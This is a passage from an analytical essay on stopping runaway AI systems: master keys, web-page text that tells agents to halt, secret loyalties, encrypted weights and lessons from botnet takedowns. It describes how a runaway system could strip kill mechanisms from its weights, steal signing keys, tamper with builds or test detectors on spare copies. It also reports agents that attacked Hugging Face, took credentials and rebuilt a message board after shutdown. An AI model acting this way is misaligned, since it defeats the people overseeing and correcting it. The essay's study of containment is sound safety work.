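The software around the model could also undo the stop. Anthropic told programmers to clear the conversation after a refusal and then continue, and its later documentation describes retrying the refused request on another model. A coding session shared on Traces shows that at least one agent program removed the string from its input. These workarounds are reasonable for a test feature, but the software running a runaway system could use them too. *Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String* describes the trick as patched. Anthropic could patch it because it hosts Claude. To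 change or withdraw a key in openly published weights, a developer would have to persuade everyone holding a copy to install a new version.

Lee and Park (2025), in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-Based LLM Agent*, tried a method that needs no secret. They put text in web pages where AI agents would read it but human visitors would not see it. The text warned the agent that its task was harmful, in the hope that its safety training would make it stop. In their first experiments, the method stopped more than 80% of malicious agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.3, and about 90% of those based on three newer models.

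A later version of the paper introduces a larger test, KillBench, whose results vary more. In runs where the agent had not already refused, the best text stopped 98% of agents with the most favourable combination of model and software, but 47% on average. When the operator had told the agent to ignore such messages, the average fell to 16%. A model stripped of its safety training still stopped in 39% of runs. Lee and Park assumed that the agent always reads the text, and they note that real effectiveness would be the rate at which the text reaches agents multiplied by the rate at which agents comply.

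The text also stopped harmless agents, which completed 79% of their tasks without it and 22% with it. A blunter text that simply ordered the agent to refuse cut the completion rate to under 1%. Without a key, the signal doesn't identify which copies the sender wants to stop, and anyone who runs a website can send it. A signed command could name its targets and prove who sent it, which is the best argument for building in a key beforehand.

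### Who would hold the key

The main objection to a master key is that it could be more dangerous than the problem it is meant to solve. One secret would control every copy of a widely used system, so a thief or a disloyal employee could disable all of them at once. Bitcoin's developers retired a key that let its holders broadcast alerts to the whole network.

The runaway system might also find the key. It could steal the signing key if the developer kept it on a connected computer. OpenAI's agents, for example, obtained credentials for the company's security systems in July 2026. Or it might examine its own weights, find the mechanism and make copies of itself without it. Khilar's result suggests that a trained phrase is vulnerable to this, while a signature check would at least not let the system forge commands.

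The danger is greatest if the key makes a system obey rather than just stop. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that advanced AI could allow a small group to seize power. One route they describe is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve its users but covertly serves one person or faction. People planning a coup have usually needed the cooperation of many others, any of whom might refuse or talk, but secretly loyal AI systems would do neither. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that a chief executive could use AI research and hacking abilities to instil loyalties that nobody else can detect. The loyal systems might not need to be a majority, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.

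A model with an obedience key known only to the key's holder has a secret loyalty that the holder can trigger. The holder may intend to use the key only in emergencies, but nobody else can confirm that, and the holder may change.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find such a loyalty. They trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme action in favour of one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that were not. Auditors who could only question the models never detected the loyalty without knowing which politician it favoured, even when they knew what kind of user triggered it. When they knew the politician, their best method succeeded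 17% of the time. Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model could pick out suspicious examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they were common.

This was a narrow loyalty in fairly small models, and the auditors could not look inside them. Still, the result suggests that outsiders need access to more than a finished model's answers. Davidson and colleagues propose auditing systems for secret loyalties, sharing the most advanced systems among several stakeholders, and having governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers.

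One reply to the objection is to split the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret into shares so that, for example, any three of five people can reconstruct it but any two learn nothing about it. With related methods, the holders can sign a command together without assembling the key in one place. A developer, a regulator, a court and two foreign partners might each hold a share.

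Suppose each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing a share to a thief and a 90% chance of being reachable in an emergency. If one person held the whole key, it would be stolen 5% of the time and unavailable 10% of the time. If any three of five holders can use the key together, a thief gets enough shares about 0.1% of the time, and enough holders are reachable 99% of the time. Requiring all five would make theft almost impossible, but the holders could then act only 59% of the time. These figures depend on the holders being independent, and a government able to put pressure on three of them would in effect hold the key alone. Gathering signatures also takes time.

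Splitting a key does not protect against a second key that the developer has kept secret, so another response is to require disclosure. The developer would announce that the key exists, that it can only stop the system, and who holds the shares, and would publish the verification key. Li and colleagues call for tools that list the triggers in a model, check that they match declared policies and detect unauthorised ones. The theorems on undetectable backdoors imply that a model could pass these checks and still contain another key. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues discussed an alternative in which the developer proves that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly, using random numbers that it did not choose. They noted that this would take considerably more computation than the training alone.

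Disclosure also makes the key less useful against a system that has spread. Publishing the verification key does not help anyone forge a command, but it lets everyone who holds the weights, and possibly the system itself, know that there is a key to remove. If the key is kept undisclosed, it may remain in more copies, but the public then has to trust whoever controls it.

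## What holding the source code and the weights allows

A developer that never built in a master key still has the source code and its own copy of the weights. It might want to understand the runaway system, predict what it will do, change it, or recall it, and having the code and weights helps with some of these much more than others.

| Aim | What the developer's own copy provides | What else the developer needs |
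|---|---|---|
| Understand the system | All of the weights, and the code that trained and ran them | Better methods of interpreting weights |
| Predict what it will do | Its response to any input the developer thinks of trying | Knowledge of what the other copies have read and which tools they have |
| Change copies elsewhere | A new version to send them | A working update channel and the signing key that the copies check |
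| Recall copies elsewhere | Nothing | The cooperation of everyone who holds a copy, or control of their machines |

### Why the code explains so little

In an ordinary program, a programmer can usually trace a behaviour to the lines of code that produce it and rewrite them. The code that runs a language model mostly turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights and turns the result back into text. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a 2025 design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, recommends making this code general enough to load many different models. Such code would run a harmless model and a dangerous one in the same way. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour without changing the code.

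Investigators can still use the harness code to see which tools and passwords a copy started with, and the training code and data to see what the developer rewarded. But having the code and weights does not guarantee that a developer will know what its model is doing. OpenAI had both for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it still took eleven and a half days to notice them.

The weights contain everything the model learned, but as billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can connect some of them to particular behaviours, as Khilar did with a trigger trained into a model. Nobody can yet use a large model's weights to determine everything it might do.

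### What an original copy is good for

A developer can experiment on its model even if it cannot interpret the weights. If a runaway copy has unaltered weights, the developer can put the original in a similar situation and watch what it does. The developer can test different wordings of a stop request before sending one, and look for inputs that confuse the model or make it refuse to continue. Experiments can also show which services the model tends to use and what it does after losing access to one of them.

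A developer could use these experiments to record thousands of the model's commands and messages, then train a classifier to pick out similar ones in network records. A developer that had put a fingerprint in the model beforehand could also recognise a copy from its answers. *CryptoTensors* (2025) also describes watermarks in the weights or the model's internal activity, which investigators can check only with access to the suspect machine.

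Predictions are less reliable when a copy has changed. Fine-tuning alters the weights, and even a copy with unaltered weights may have accumulated weeks of notes and instructions that the developer has never seen. Tests also miss rare behaviour. If 10,000 tests produce no dangerous response, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. Copies that together made a million decisions a day could then make about 300 dangerous ones.

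At stage 3, anyone with the weights can run the same tests as the developer, and a runaway system could use a spare copy of itself to find out what a detector misses.

### The argument that no general check for harm can exist

Some computer scientists argue that prediction fails in principle, however much of the system the developer holds. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, imagine a procedure called Harm. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running the program on that input would harm people. Their proof that Harm cannot exist has four steps:

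1. Take any program T and any input I. Nobody needs to know what T does, but it runs in isolation and so harms no one by itself.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. Ask Harm about the new program. It is harmful exactly when T finishes, so the answer reveals whether T finishes on I.
4. In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure can answer that question correctly for every program and input. Harm would be such a procedure, so it cannot exist.

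Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program on any input. Deciding whether the machine is harmful would then be as hard as deciding it for all programs. Co-author Iyad Rahwan said in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that, in practice, people might never know whether the check was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the harmful AI.

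The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but objects to the conclusion people have drawn from it. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, engineers can prove things about a particular program, especially if they wrote it to be checked, and they have done so for an operating system. CSER adds that designers could build a highly capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Some programming languages already impose a similar limit. A commenter in the online discussion *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* gives the example of Coq, which accepts only programs it can prove will finish.

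Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They wrote that formal proofs work only for very restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. They also allowed that an approximate check could work, with a very small but never zero error rate. In the 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they acknowledged that people run billions of unproven programs every day without disaster, but doubted that this record would hold for a superintelligence.

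One of their own examples now supports CSER's argument. "Busy beavers" are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 2016, researchers believed that about 40 programs with five internal states would run forever, but could not prove it. An online collaboration settled all of them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, although no general method can determine whether programs of every size will stop.

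CSER is right about what the theorem rules out, but its reply is more useful to people designing future systems than to people facing a runaway language model. That model's weights came from training, and nobody arranged them to make proofs easy. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

The theorem also matters less to people who have already decided to shut a system down. It rules out a perfect filter that blocks harmful programs and lets harmless ones run, but cutting the power stops both kinds without anyone having to tell them apart.

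### Changing copies that run elsewhere

Software companies routinely change programs on machines they don't own through an update channel. The installed program regularly contacts a known address and downloads any new version it finds there. It then checks the company's digital signature against a verification key that came with the program, and installs the new version only if the signature is valid. A developer could use such a channel to send out a version that shuts itself down.

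The signing key matters more here than the source code. An outsider with all of the source code could write a perfect update, but the installed programs would reject it without a valid signature. They would also reject an update from a developer that had lost its signing key. A thief with the key could send an update to every machine that trusts it, so the key is as dangerous to hold as a master key.

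A file of weights has no update channel, so it stays the same until someone replaces it. Any update channel belongs to the harness or another program around the model. A developer might therefore be able to stop copies that run inside its own desktop application, but not copies of the same model that run in software other people wrote. A runaway system that controls its machine could also block the update address or replace the verification key. Still, a copy that checks for updates reveals its network address, which helps defenders find it even if it rejects the updates.

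Updates can also arrive too late. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report which found that AI could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Similarly, a developer that published the code of a stop update before distributing it would warn a runaway system before the update reached it.

### Whether developers can trust their own programs

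Source code may not be a reliable account even of the programs the developer wrote, including its monitoring and shutdown tools. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a program can have a hidden function that appears nowhere in its source code.

The example uses a compiler, a program that translates source code into the form a computer runs. The compiler for the language C is itself written in C, so programmers use the old compiler to build the new one. Information can pass from one compiler to the next without appearing in the source code. For example, a programmer has to specify once in the compiler's source code that a certain symbol stands for character number 11. After that, the source code can use the symbol alone, because the compiler that builds the new version already contains the number.

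Thompson used this to hide a way into Unix:

1. Thompson added a passage to the compiler's source code that recognised the Unix login program. When the compiler built that program, it would make it accept a password known to Thompson as well as each user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this.
2. Thompson added a second passage that recognised the compiler's own source code. When the compiler built a new compiler, it would insert both passages.
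3. Thompson built this altered source code once, with the ordinary compiler, and installed the result.
4. Thompson deleted both passages from the source code. The installed compiler put them back every time someone used it to build a new compiler, so the source was clean and the login program still accepted the extra password.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, Thompson did carry out the attack he described inside the organisation, and someone noticed because a mistake made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. David A. Wheeler later described a systematic test in his PhD dissertation. Investigators compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and compare the output with what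 the suspect compiler produces. If both builds are repeatable, a difference means that the suspect compiler does not match its source.

If a runaway system has had administrator rights on the machines where its developer builds software, reading the shutdown tool's source code would not show that the installed tool works, because the system could have tampered with the build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which several parties build the same source code separately and check that the results are identical. This would reveal tampering on one party's machines. If every party used the same altered compiler, however, the results would match and the check would miss the tampering.

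### Weights that run only with a key

Since a developer cannot recall weights that others hold, it might try to make stolen weights useless, for example by encrypting them so that anyone who takes the file also needs a key.

An ordinary encrypted file has to be decrypted before a computer can use it, and a thief could copy it then. In 2010 Paul Christiano proposed a way to avoid this in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. It relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and get an encrypted result without decrypting either. A person would encrypt a dangerous AI and run it in that form. Its answers would also be encrypted, and only the holder of the private key could read them.

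Christiano's box also has a filter. An automatic test examines the encrypted answer, and the key holder first decrypts a single bit that shows whether the answer passed. If it failed, nobody reads it. The box provides a strong guarantee because an AI inside it could not detectably affect the outside world without breaking the encryption.

This arrangement would also protect against stolen copies, a benefit Christiano did not discuss. A stolen copy could run, but it could not send a readable command to any tool, so it would be harmless unless the key holder acted. A copy with a master key, by contrast, would be dangerous until the key holder used the key.

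Christiano warned that the guarantee could fail if equipment using the private key leaked it, for example through radio emissions. In the comments, another contributor thought it very unlikely that people could verify an AI built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe one. Christiano agreed that verification was the weak point but defended the box.

A more immediate obstacle is that encrypted computation is slow. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, ran GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, on one H100 chip. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds, and producing each token then took 544 seconds. At that rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take more than six days. For Llama-3-8B, which is over 60 times as large, they project about 26 minutes per token, counting only the most time-consuming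 operation.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) sped up a single step with a system called Themis, which ran 128 tokens through Llama-3-8B once in 366 seconds, also on one H100.

Both systems encrypt the user's text to keep it from the company running the model, but leave the weights readable on that company's machine, so neither is Christiano's kind of box. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) notes that a model's owner can instead have the weights encrypted to avoid sharing them with the server. This is even slower, because the server then has to multiply encrypted numbers together. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes such multiplication as needing substantially more computation than the other operations.

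Confidential computing is much faster because it decrypts the weights, but only inside a part of the machine that the chip isolates from everything else. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the model's owner stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key in a separate service. When a machine wants to run the model, its hardware measures the program it has loaded and signs the result. The key service checks the signed result and releases the key only if the machine has loaded the approved program. The owner can keep the service offline except when a machine needs the key.

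In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the same machine with confidential computing on and off. With it on, well-configured models ran about 1–3% slower, standard software could run 30–40% slower, and training took 10–13% longer. They did not measure security, and their company, Confidential.ai, has an interest in the technology.

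| Method | What it hides from the machine's operator | Cost in speed | Where the protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption of the prompt | The user's text | Minutes per token, even for small models | The operator can copy the weights |
| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | The weights and the model's answers | Higher still | Anyone who gets the private key can decrypt both |
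| Confidential computing | The weights and the user's text | About 1–3% when well configured | Physical attack, flaws in the approved program, or a dishonest key administrator |

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists those limits of confidential computing, along with indirect leaks such as those from timing. In October 2025 The Hacker News reported a practical attack in which researchers with physical access to servers extracted the secret keys that the hardware uses to sign its statements. They could use these keys to run AI workloads without the protection while appearing to have it. A determined government or a data centre's own staff could get such access more easily than a remote thief.

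Confidential computing also doesn't limit what a running model can do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and encrypted weights would not have prevented that. Withholding the key stops new machines from loading the model, but a machine that already has the weights in memory can keep running it. NVIDIA confirms that the operator can still end the program or cut the power. Otherwise, the machine will stop only if its chips need regular permission to run and that permission is withheld.

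The weights have to be encrypted before they are stolen. The developer normally has unencrypted weights when training ends, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup can defeat the encryption. They suggest destroying the unencrypted copy or training the model inside protected hardware, so that in some cases even the developer never has direct access to the weights. A developer that did this would give up some of the experiments described above in return for a lower risk of theft.

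### Releasing open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights chooses to give up the ability to recall them. It can take down the download page, change the licence for later versions and ask people to delete their files, but copies already on other people's computers will still work. The developer can't recall stolen weights either, though there are usually fewer holders to pursue.

The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows when a developer loses control over copies of its model. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the full weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Until the weights were released, Moonshot could alter or withdraw every copy. It used this control to reduce the model's ability to write working attacks on software, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1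 Pro*. If Moonshot finds after that that it missed something, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Others can also try to restore the lost ability by fine-tuning.

Open-weight models are only months behind the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that hosted models had already reached. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index and found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

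The gap may be wider than these figures suggest. An earlier estimate, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers may train on the public questions, on purpose or by accident. Even if the gap is ten months, a developer that keeps its model hosted only delays when people can download something about as capable.

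Running such a model is still harder than downloading it. Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take at least 35 H100 GPUs to hold in memory. Few individuals have that much hardware, so most of those who can run the full model are organisations or cloud customers.

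## What happened when people tried to stop software that had spread

People were trying to stop worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, long before anyone worried about recalling a model's weights. They have also spent decades dismantling botnets. These efforts provide figures for how much of a spreading program people can find, stop and remove.

### Stop signals already in the software

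Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on 2 November 1988 to demonstrate how weak network security was. He wanted it to spread widely without attracting attention, so he had to keep copies from piling up on any one computer. According to the US appeals court judgment in *United States v. Morris* (Second Circuit, 1991), the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy and moved on if it did.

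The Morris worm asked each computer whether it already had a copy, so owners could defend a computer by programming it to answer yes falsely. Morris foresaw this and made the worm copy itself anyway after every seventh yes. This weakened a stop signal that other people could have used, and it was largely why he lost control of the worm. He underestimated how often copies would ask, and they accumulated until machines crashed. He had also expected copies to disappear whenever someone shut a computer down, typically every week or two, but new ones arrived much faster.

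When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm. The network route was clogged, so the message arrived too late. Morris had all the source code but no way to reach the copies.

The Morris worm of 1988 infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, and university experts removed it from most sites within two days, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Costs ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Many of the infected sites were research centres with computer experts on hand, and most owners of infected home computers have since had less help.

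WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded payment, also contained a stop signal. It began spreading on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Each copy first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address and shut itself down if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address until Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found it while studying the worm. He registered it on the afternoon of 12 May for about $11, without knowing what would happen. After that, copies that could reach the address stopped before encrypting anything or spreading further.

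WannaCry's kill switch is the closest recorded example of a master key that worked against copies nobody had located. It worked because nearly every copy was identical and checked a web address for the signal to stop. Even so, files that were already encrypted stayed encrypted, machines that couldn't reach the address weren't protected, and someone had to keep the address online. Within days, other people were circulating altered versions, including one without the check. More than a year later, a variant interrupted production at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC.

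### Cutting copies off from their operators

Most botnets are controlled by commands from their operators, so defenders can attack the channel that carries the commands. The largest early attempt to do this was against Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited four weeks before it appeared, but about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

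Every copy of the Conficker worm generated a new list of 250 domain names (Internet addresses such as example.com) each day, the same for every copy, and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one to reach the copies, whereas defenders had to block all 250 every day. A coalition of companies, researchers and Internet bodies, later called the Conficker Working Group, began blocking them in early 2009.

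The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day. The defenders had less than three weeks to get more than 100 countries to help block them, according to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. They largely succeeded. But the new version also let copies pass updates directly to one another, and nearly a million computers had received it. Two small errors by the defenders in March 2009 had given the author access to these computers, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015).

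The group contained Conficker but did not eradicate it. Infected machines now contacted servers that the group controlled, which let it count the infections. But the group could not use those servers to delete the worm, because Conficker ran only programs that carried its author's digital signature. Conficker also blocked Windows updates and security websites, which made automatic repair harder.

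Asghari and colleagues used the contact records to follow the clean-up until September 2014. The attackers had abandoned the botnet years earlier, yet nearly a million machines were still infected. Germany, Japan and several other countries had set up national centres to help Internet providers warn customers and repair their computers. The centres had no visible effect on the clean-up rate, although staff at the German one said much of the country's response to Conficker came before it opened. Infections disappeared more slowly than computers running Windows XP, an ageing version of Windows.

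This is the best long-term measurement of a clean-up, but it may be too pessimistic about what people could do in an emergency, because some Internet providers may have decided that a botnet without a controller was not worth cleaning up. Members of the working group said their biggest failure was in cleaning infected machines, though some doubted that complete removal had ever been realistic.

Sality, a botnet first observed in 2003, had no central server to seize. Infected machines passed orders directly to one another. Each kept a list of other infected machines, checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online, and eventually dropped those that did not answer. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the security company and its partners used this routine against the botnet on 31 August 2026. Sality never checked who was joining the network, so the defenders could join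 it, get the genuine entries removed from the lists and insert their own machines. The defenders could not contact most infected machines, which were behind firewalls, and had to wait for those machines to contact them.

The international operation against the Sality botnet cut its operator off from more than 15,000 machines but left the malware running on them. Sality checked for the operator's signature on the programs it received, which would explain why the defenders did not send an uninstaller. It could also spread without orders by attaching itself to other programs, so cutting off the operator would not by itself stop new infections. According to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, was working with Internet providers to find and notify the victims. CircleID's *International Operation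 Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* reports that investigators have linked more than 11 million Internet addresses to Sality over its lifetime.

Operators can also keep several channels in reserve for sending instructions to the machines they control. TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products* (2026) reports that Glassworm, which stole software developers' passwords and access keys, used a blockchain, the BitTorrent file-sharing network, Google Calendar and rented servers. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) says that the company, Google and Shadowserver disrupted all four channels at 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026. If they had closed the channels one at a time, the operators could have used a remaining one to send the machines new instructions.

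### Ordering copies to stop or delete themselves

Defenders can do more if the software accepts their commands. In April 2011 a US court let the authorities replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. When an infected computer in the United States contacted the new servers for instructions, they sent back a command to stop running Coreflood. The program started again whenever the computer restarted, and the servers sent the same command each time it reconnected.

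This prevented the operators from updating Coreflood, though it did not remove it. They had been changing the program faster than antivirus companies could learn to recognise it, and the companies could now catch up. Prosecutors told the court that daily requests from US computers had fallen from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000 in nine days. A stopped copy sends no requests until its computer restarts, so the drop includes both copies that had stopped and copies that owners had removed. The FBI sent uninstall orders only to computers whose owners had consented in writing, about 19,000 in all.

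Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected machines. It had infected about 1.6 million computers in the months before January 2021, when police in eight countries took over its servers. The German police used the servers to send the infected machines a program that would uninstall Emotet on 25 April. The delay gave owners time to look for other malware that Emotet had installed, which the uninstaller would not remove.

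Emotet returned in November, less than ten months after the takeover, when its operators installed a new version through TrickBot, a different botnet that was still running. No old copy had to survive, because the operators still had the code and another way to distribute it.

Something similar happened with Qakbot. In August 2023 the FBI redirected Qakbot's traffic, identified more than 700,000 infected computers and instructed them to download an uninstaller. That December, Microsoft detected a new campaign distributing Qakbot. In both cases, the police removed many copies but did not stop everyone who could make more.

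The PlugX operation used a delete command that the malware already contained. PlugX was spying software used by Mustang Panda, a hacking group that US authorities link to the Chinese government. In September 2023, the French company Sekoia found a server that controlled infected machines, and French police had taken control of it by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. The delete command made PlugX delete the files it had created, stop running and then delete itself.

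The FBI deleted the PlugX malware from about 4,258 US computers and networks, under nine warrants that the Justice Department obtained between August 2024 and the end of the operation on 3 January 2025 (Justice Department, 2025). Before using the deletion method on these computers, the FBI checked that it would not disturb their normal functions or collect their contents.

It is hard to say what share that was. At least 45,000 US Internet addresses had contacted the control server since September 2023, according to Vumetric's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025). Dividing one figure by the other gives about 9%, but that is probably far too low because many Internet providers change their customers' addresses. Asghari and colleagues note that counting addresses can overstate the number of machines tenfold within days. On the other hand, some copies never contacted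 the server while the warrants were in force. This version of PlugX also spread on USB drives, which a command sent over the Internet cannot clean while they are unplugged.

### Cleaning up after AI agents

The clean-up after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 differed from these cases because OpenAI was hosting the model. Once it stopped the test runs, there were no stray copies of the weights to find. But people had to separately remove the programs and passwords the agents had left on other machines and reverse the settings they had changed.

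The agents controlled the hijacked Hugging Face servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own website. A small program on each server checked the dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results there. Hugging Face described the attackers' control system as moving itself among public services, so closing one account was not enough. Its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. They then began replacing passwords and keys, not only the ones they knew the agents had stolen.

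OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. Deleting the agents' programs would not have been enough, because they had obtained a signing key that let them create new administrator credentials at any time. To regain control of a system like this, defenders need to replace the keys it has taken as well as remove every copy.

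Staff took the agents' message board offline on 5 July. Three days later, agents created a new one on another server by writing messages into folder names. Some of these agents used a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was available. The model may have learned to use such boards during that training, in which case the habit was in its weights and cleaning the servers could not remove it. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in total.

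### Systems built to have no owner

Unlike botnets, which criminals run in secret, the digital currency Bitcoin operates openly with no one in charge. It runs on thousands of independently owned computers that keep matching copies of a shared ledger. In August 2010 someone exploited a flaw to create 184 billion bitcoins. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, repaired the damage and added an alert system. Every copy of the software accepted alerts signed with a secret key.

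For a few months in 2010, Bitcoin had a master key that could restrict copies of its software all over the world. Anyone who held it could send an alert that put the software into a safe mode, in which it refused commands that handled money. Nakamoto removed this power in December 2010, but the key could still send warnings, so a holder could start a panic with a false alarm. Flaws in the alert code also allowed a malicious alert to crash copies of the software. Several people had the key, and nobody could be certain who else did.

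Bitcoin's developers removed the alert system from their main software in 2016. In January 2017 they sent a final alert that overrode all others, and in July 2018 they published the secret key so that having it no longer gave anyone special power. They could not withdraw the key all at once because some users were still running old software that accepted alerts signed with it. Retiring a master key therefore poses the same difficulty as using one, because every copy has to receive the change.

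Ethereum, another blockchain network, had no such key in 2016, when an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund was itself a program running on Ethereum, and its rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for about four weeks. In that time, developers first planned to have the network's miners, who add new entries to the ledger, refuse transactions involving the stolen money. They dropped the plan after researchers found that it would let attackers overload the network.

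Ethereum's developers then released software that rewrote the ledger from an agreed point and moved the money into an account from which investors could reclaim it. The change took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. Nobody could impose it, so it depended on participants choosing to install the software, and about 85% of miners did. Others rejected the change on principle and continued the original ledger as Ethereum Classic, in which the theft was not reversed.

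The fork shows that a large group can change a system that nobody controls. People sometimes cite it as a hopeful example for that reason, but it is less encouraging for AI systems. Investors on the new ledger got their money back even though the old one continued. If 85% of the people running a dangerous AI model agreed to stop, the remaining 15% could still harm everybody.

### What determined how much control people regained

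The table gives the time taken to reach the result in the column before it.

| Case | Command channel | Who could give orders | Did it adapt? | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | None | Nobody | No | Removed from most sites | 2 days |
| Conficker, from 2008 | Changing domain names | Its author, who kept the signing key | Yes, through new versions | Nearly a million machines still infected | 6 years |
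| Bitcoin alert key, 2010–2018 | Signed alerts | Several people, with no complete list | Not applicable | Developers retired the key | About 2 years |
| Coreflood, 2011 | Central servers | US authorities, after seizing them | Yes, until the seizure | US requests down by nearly 90% | 9 days |
| Ethereum, 2016 | None | Nobody | Dissenters kept the old ledger | About 85% of miners switched | 33 days |
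| WannaCry, 2017 | One web address | Whoever owned the address | Only when people altered it | Most new damage stopped | Hours |
| Emotet, 2021 | Several layers of servers | Police, after taking them over | Operators rebuilt it that year | Machines ordered to uninstall; share cleaned unclear | 3 months |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Several layers of servers | FBI, after taking them over | New version that December | Machines ordered to uninstall; share cleaned unclear | Days |
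| PlugX, 2024–2025 | A control server | French police, after taking it over | No | About 4,258 US computers and networks cleaned | About 5 months |
| Glassworm, 2026 | Four separate channels | Its operators | Unclear | Operators cut off | All channels at once |
| Sality, 2026 | Infected machines themselves | Its operator, who kept the signing key | No | Over 15,000 machines cut off but not cleaned | 23 years after it appeared |
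| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Shared storage and public websites | Agents with access | Yes, within days | Known agents stopped; one model version missed at first | 10 days from the alert |

Defenders got the fastest results when the software would act on a signal they could send. Coreflood and PlugX accepted commands from whoever controlled the server. Conficker and Sality checked signatures, so defenders who took over their channels could block orders but not give them. Signature checks would keep strangers from issuing a developer's stop command, but when a hostile operator holds the key, the same checks keep defenders from issuing one.

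None of the botnet operations provides evidence of complete eradication. Officials usually report how many machines they reached but seldom how many they missed. Conficker has the most thorough record of remaining infections. That record is discouraging, but it exists only because the defenders were able to keep counting. For most of the others, an absence of reported infections could mean that the copies are gone or that nobody is looking for them.

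The software's return also depended on whether anyone still wanted to use it. Conficker never regained its strength after its author abandoned it, even with a million machines infected. Emotet and Qakbot were removed much more thoroughly, but they returned because people still had the code and a reason to use it. An open-weight model could return in the same way.

### How far malware is a guide to AI

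A runaway AI system could be much harder to contain than a botnet. When defenders cut a botnet's command channel, the infected machines mostly sit idle because they receive no new instructions. A copy of a capable model can make its own plans, so it may keep acting after it is cut off from other copies, even if they can no longer coordinate. The police would also have no operator to arrest, unless a person is helping the system.

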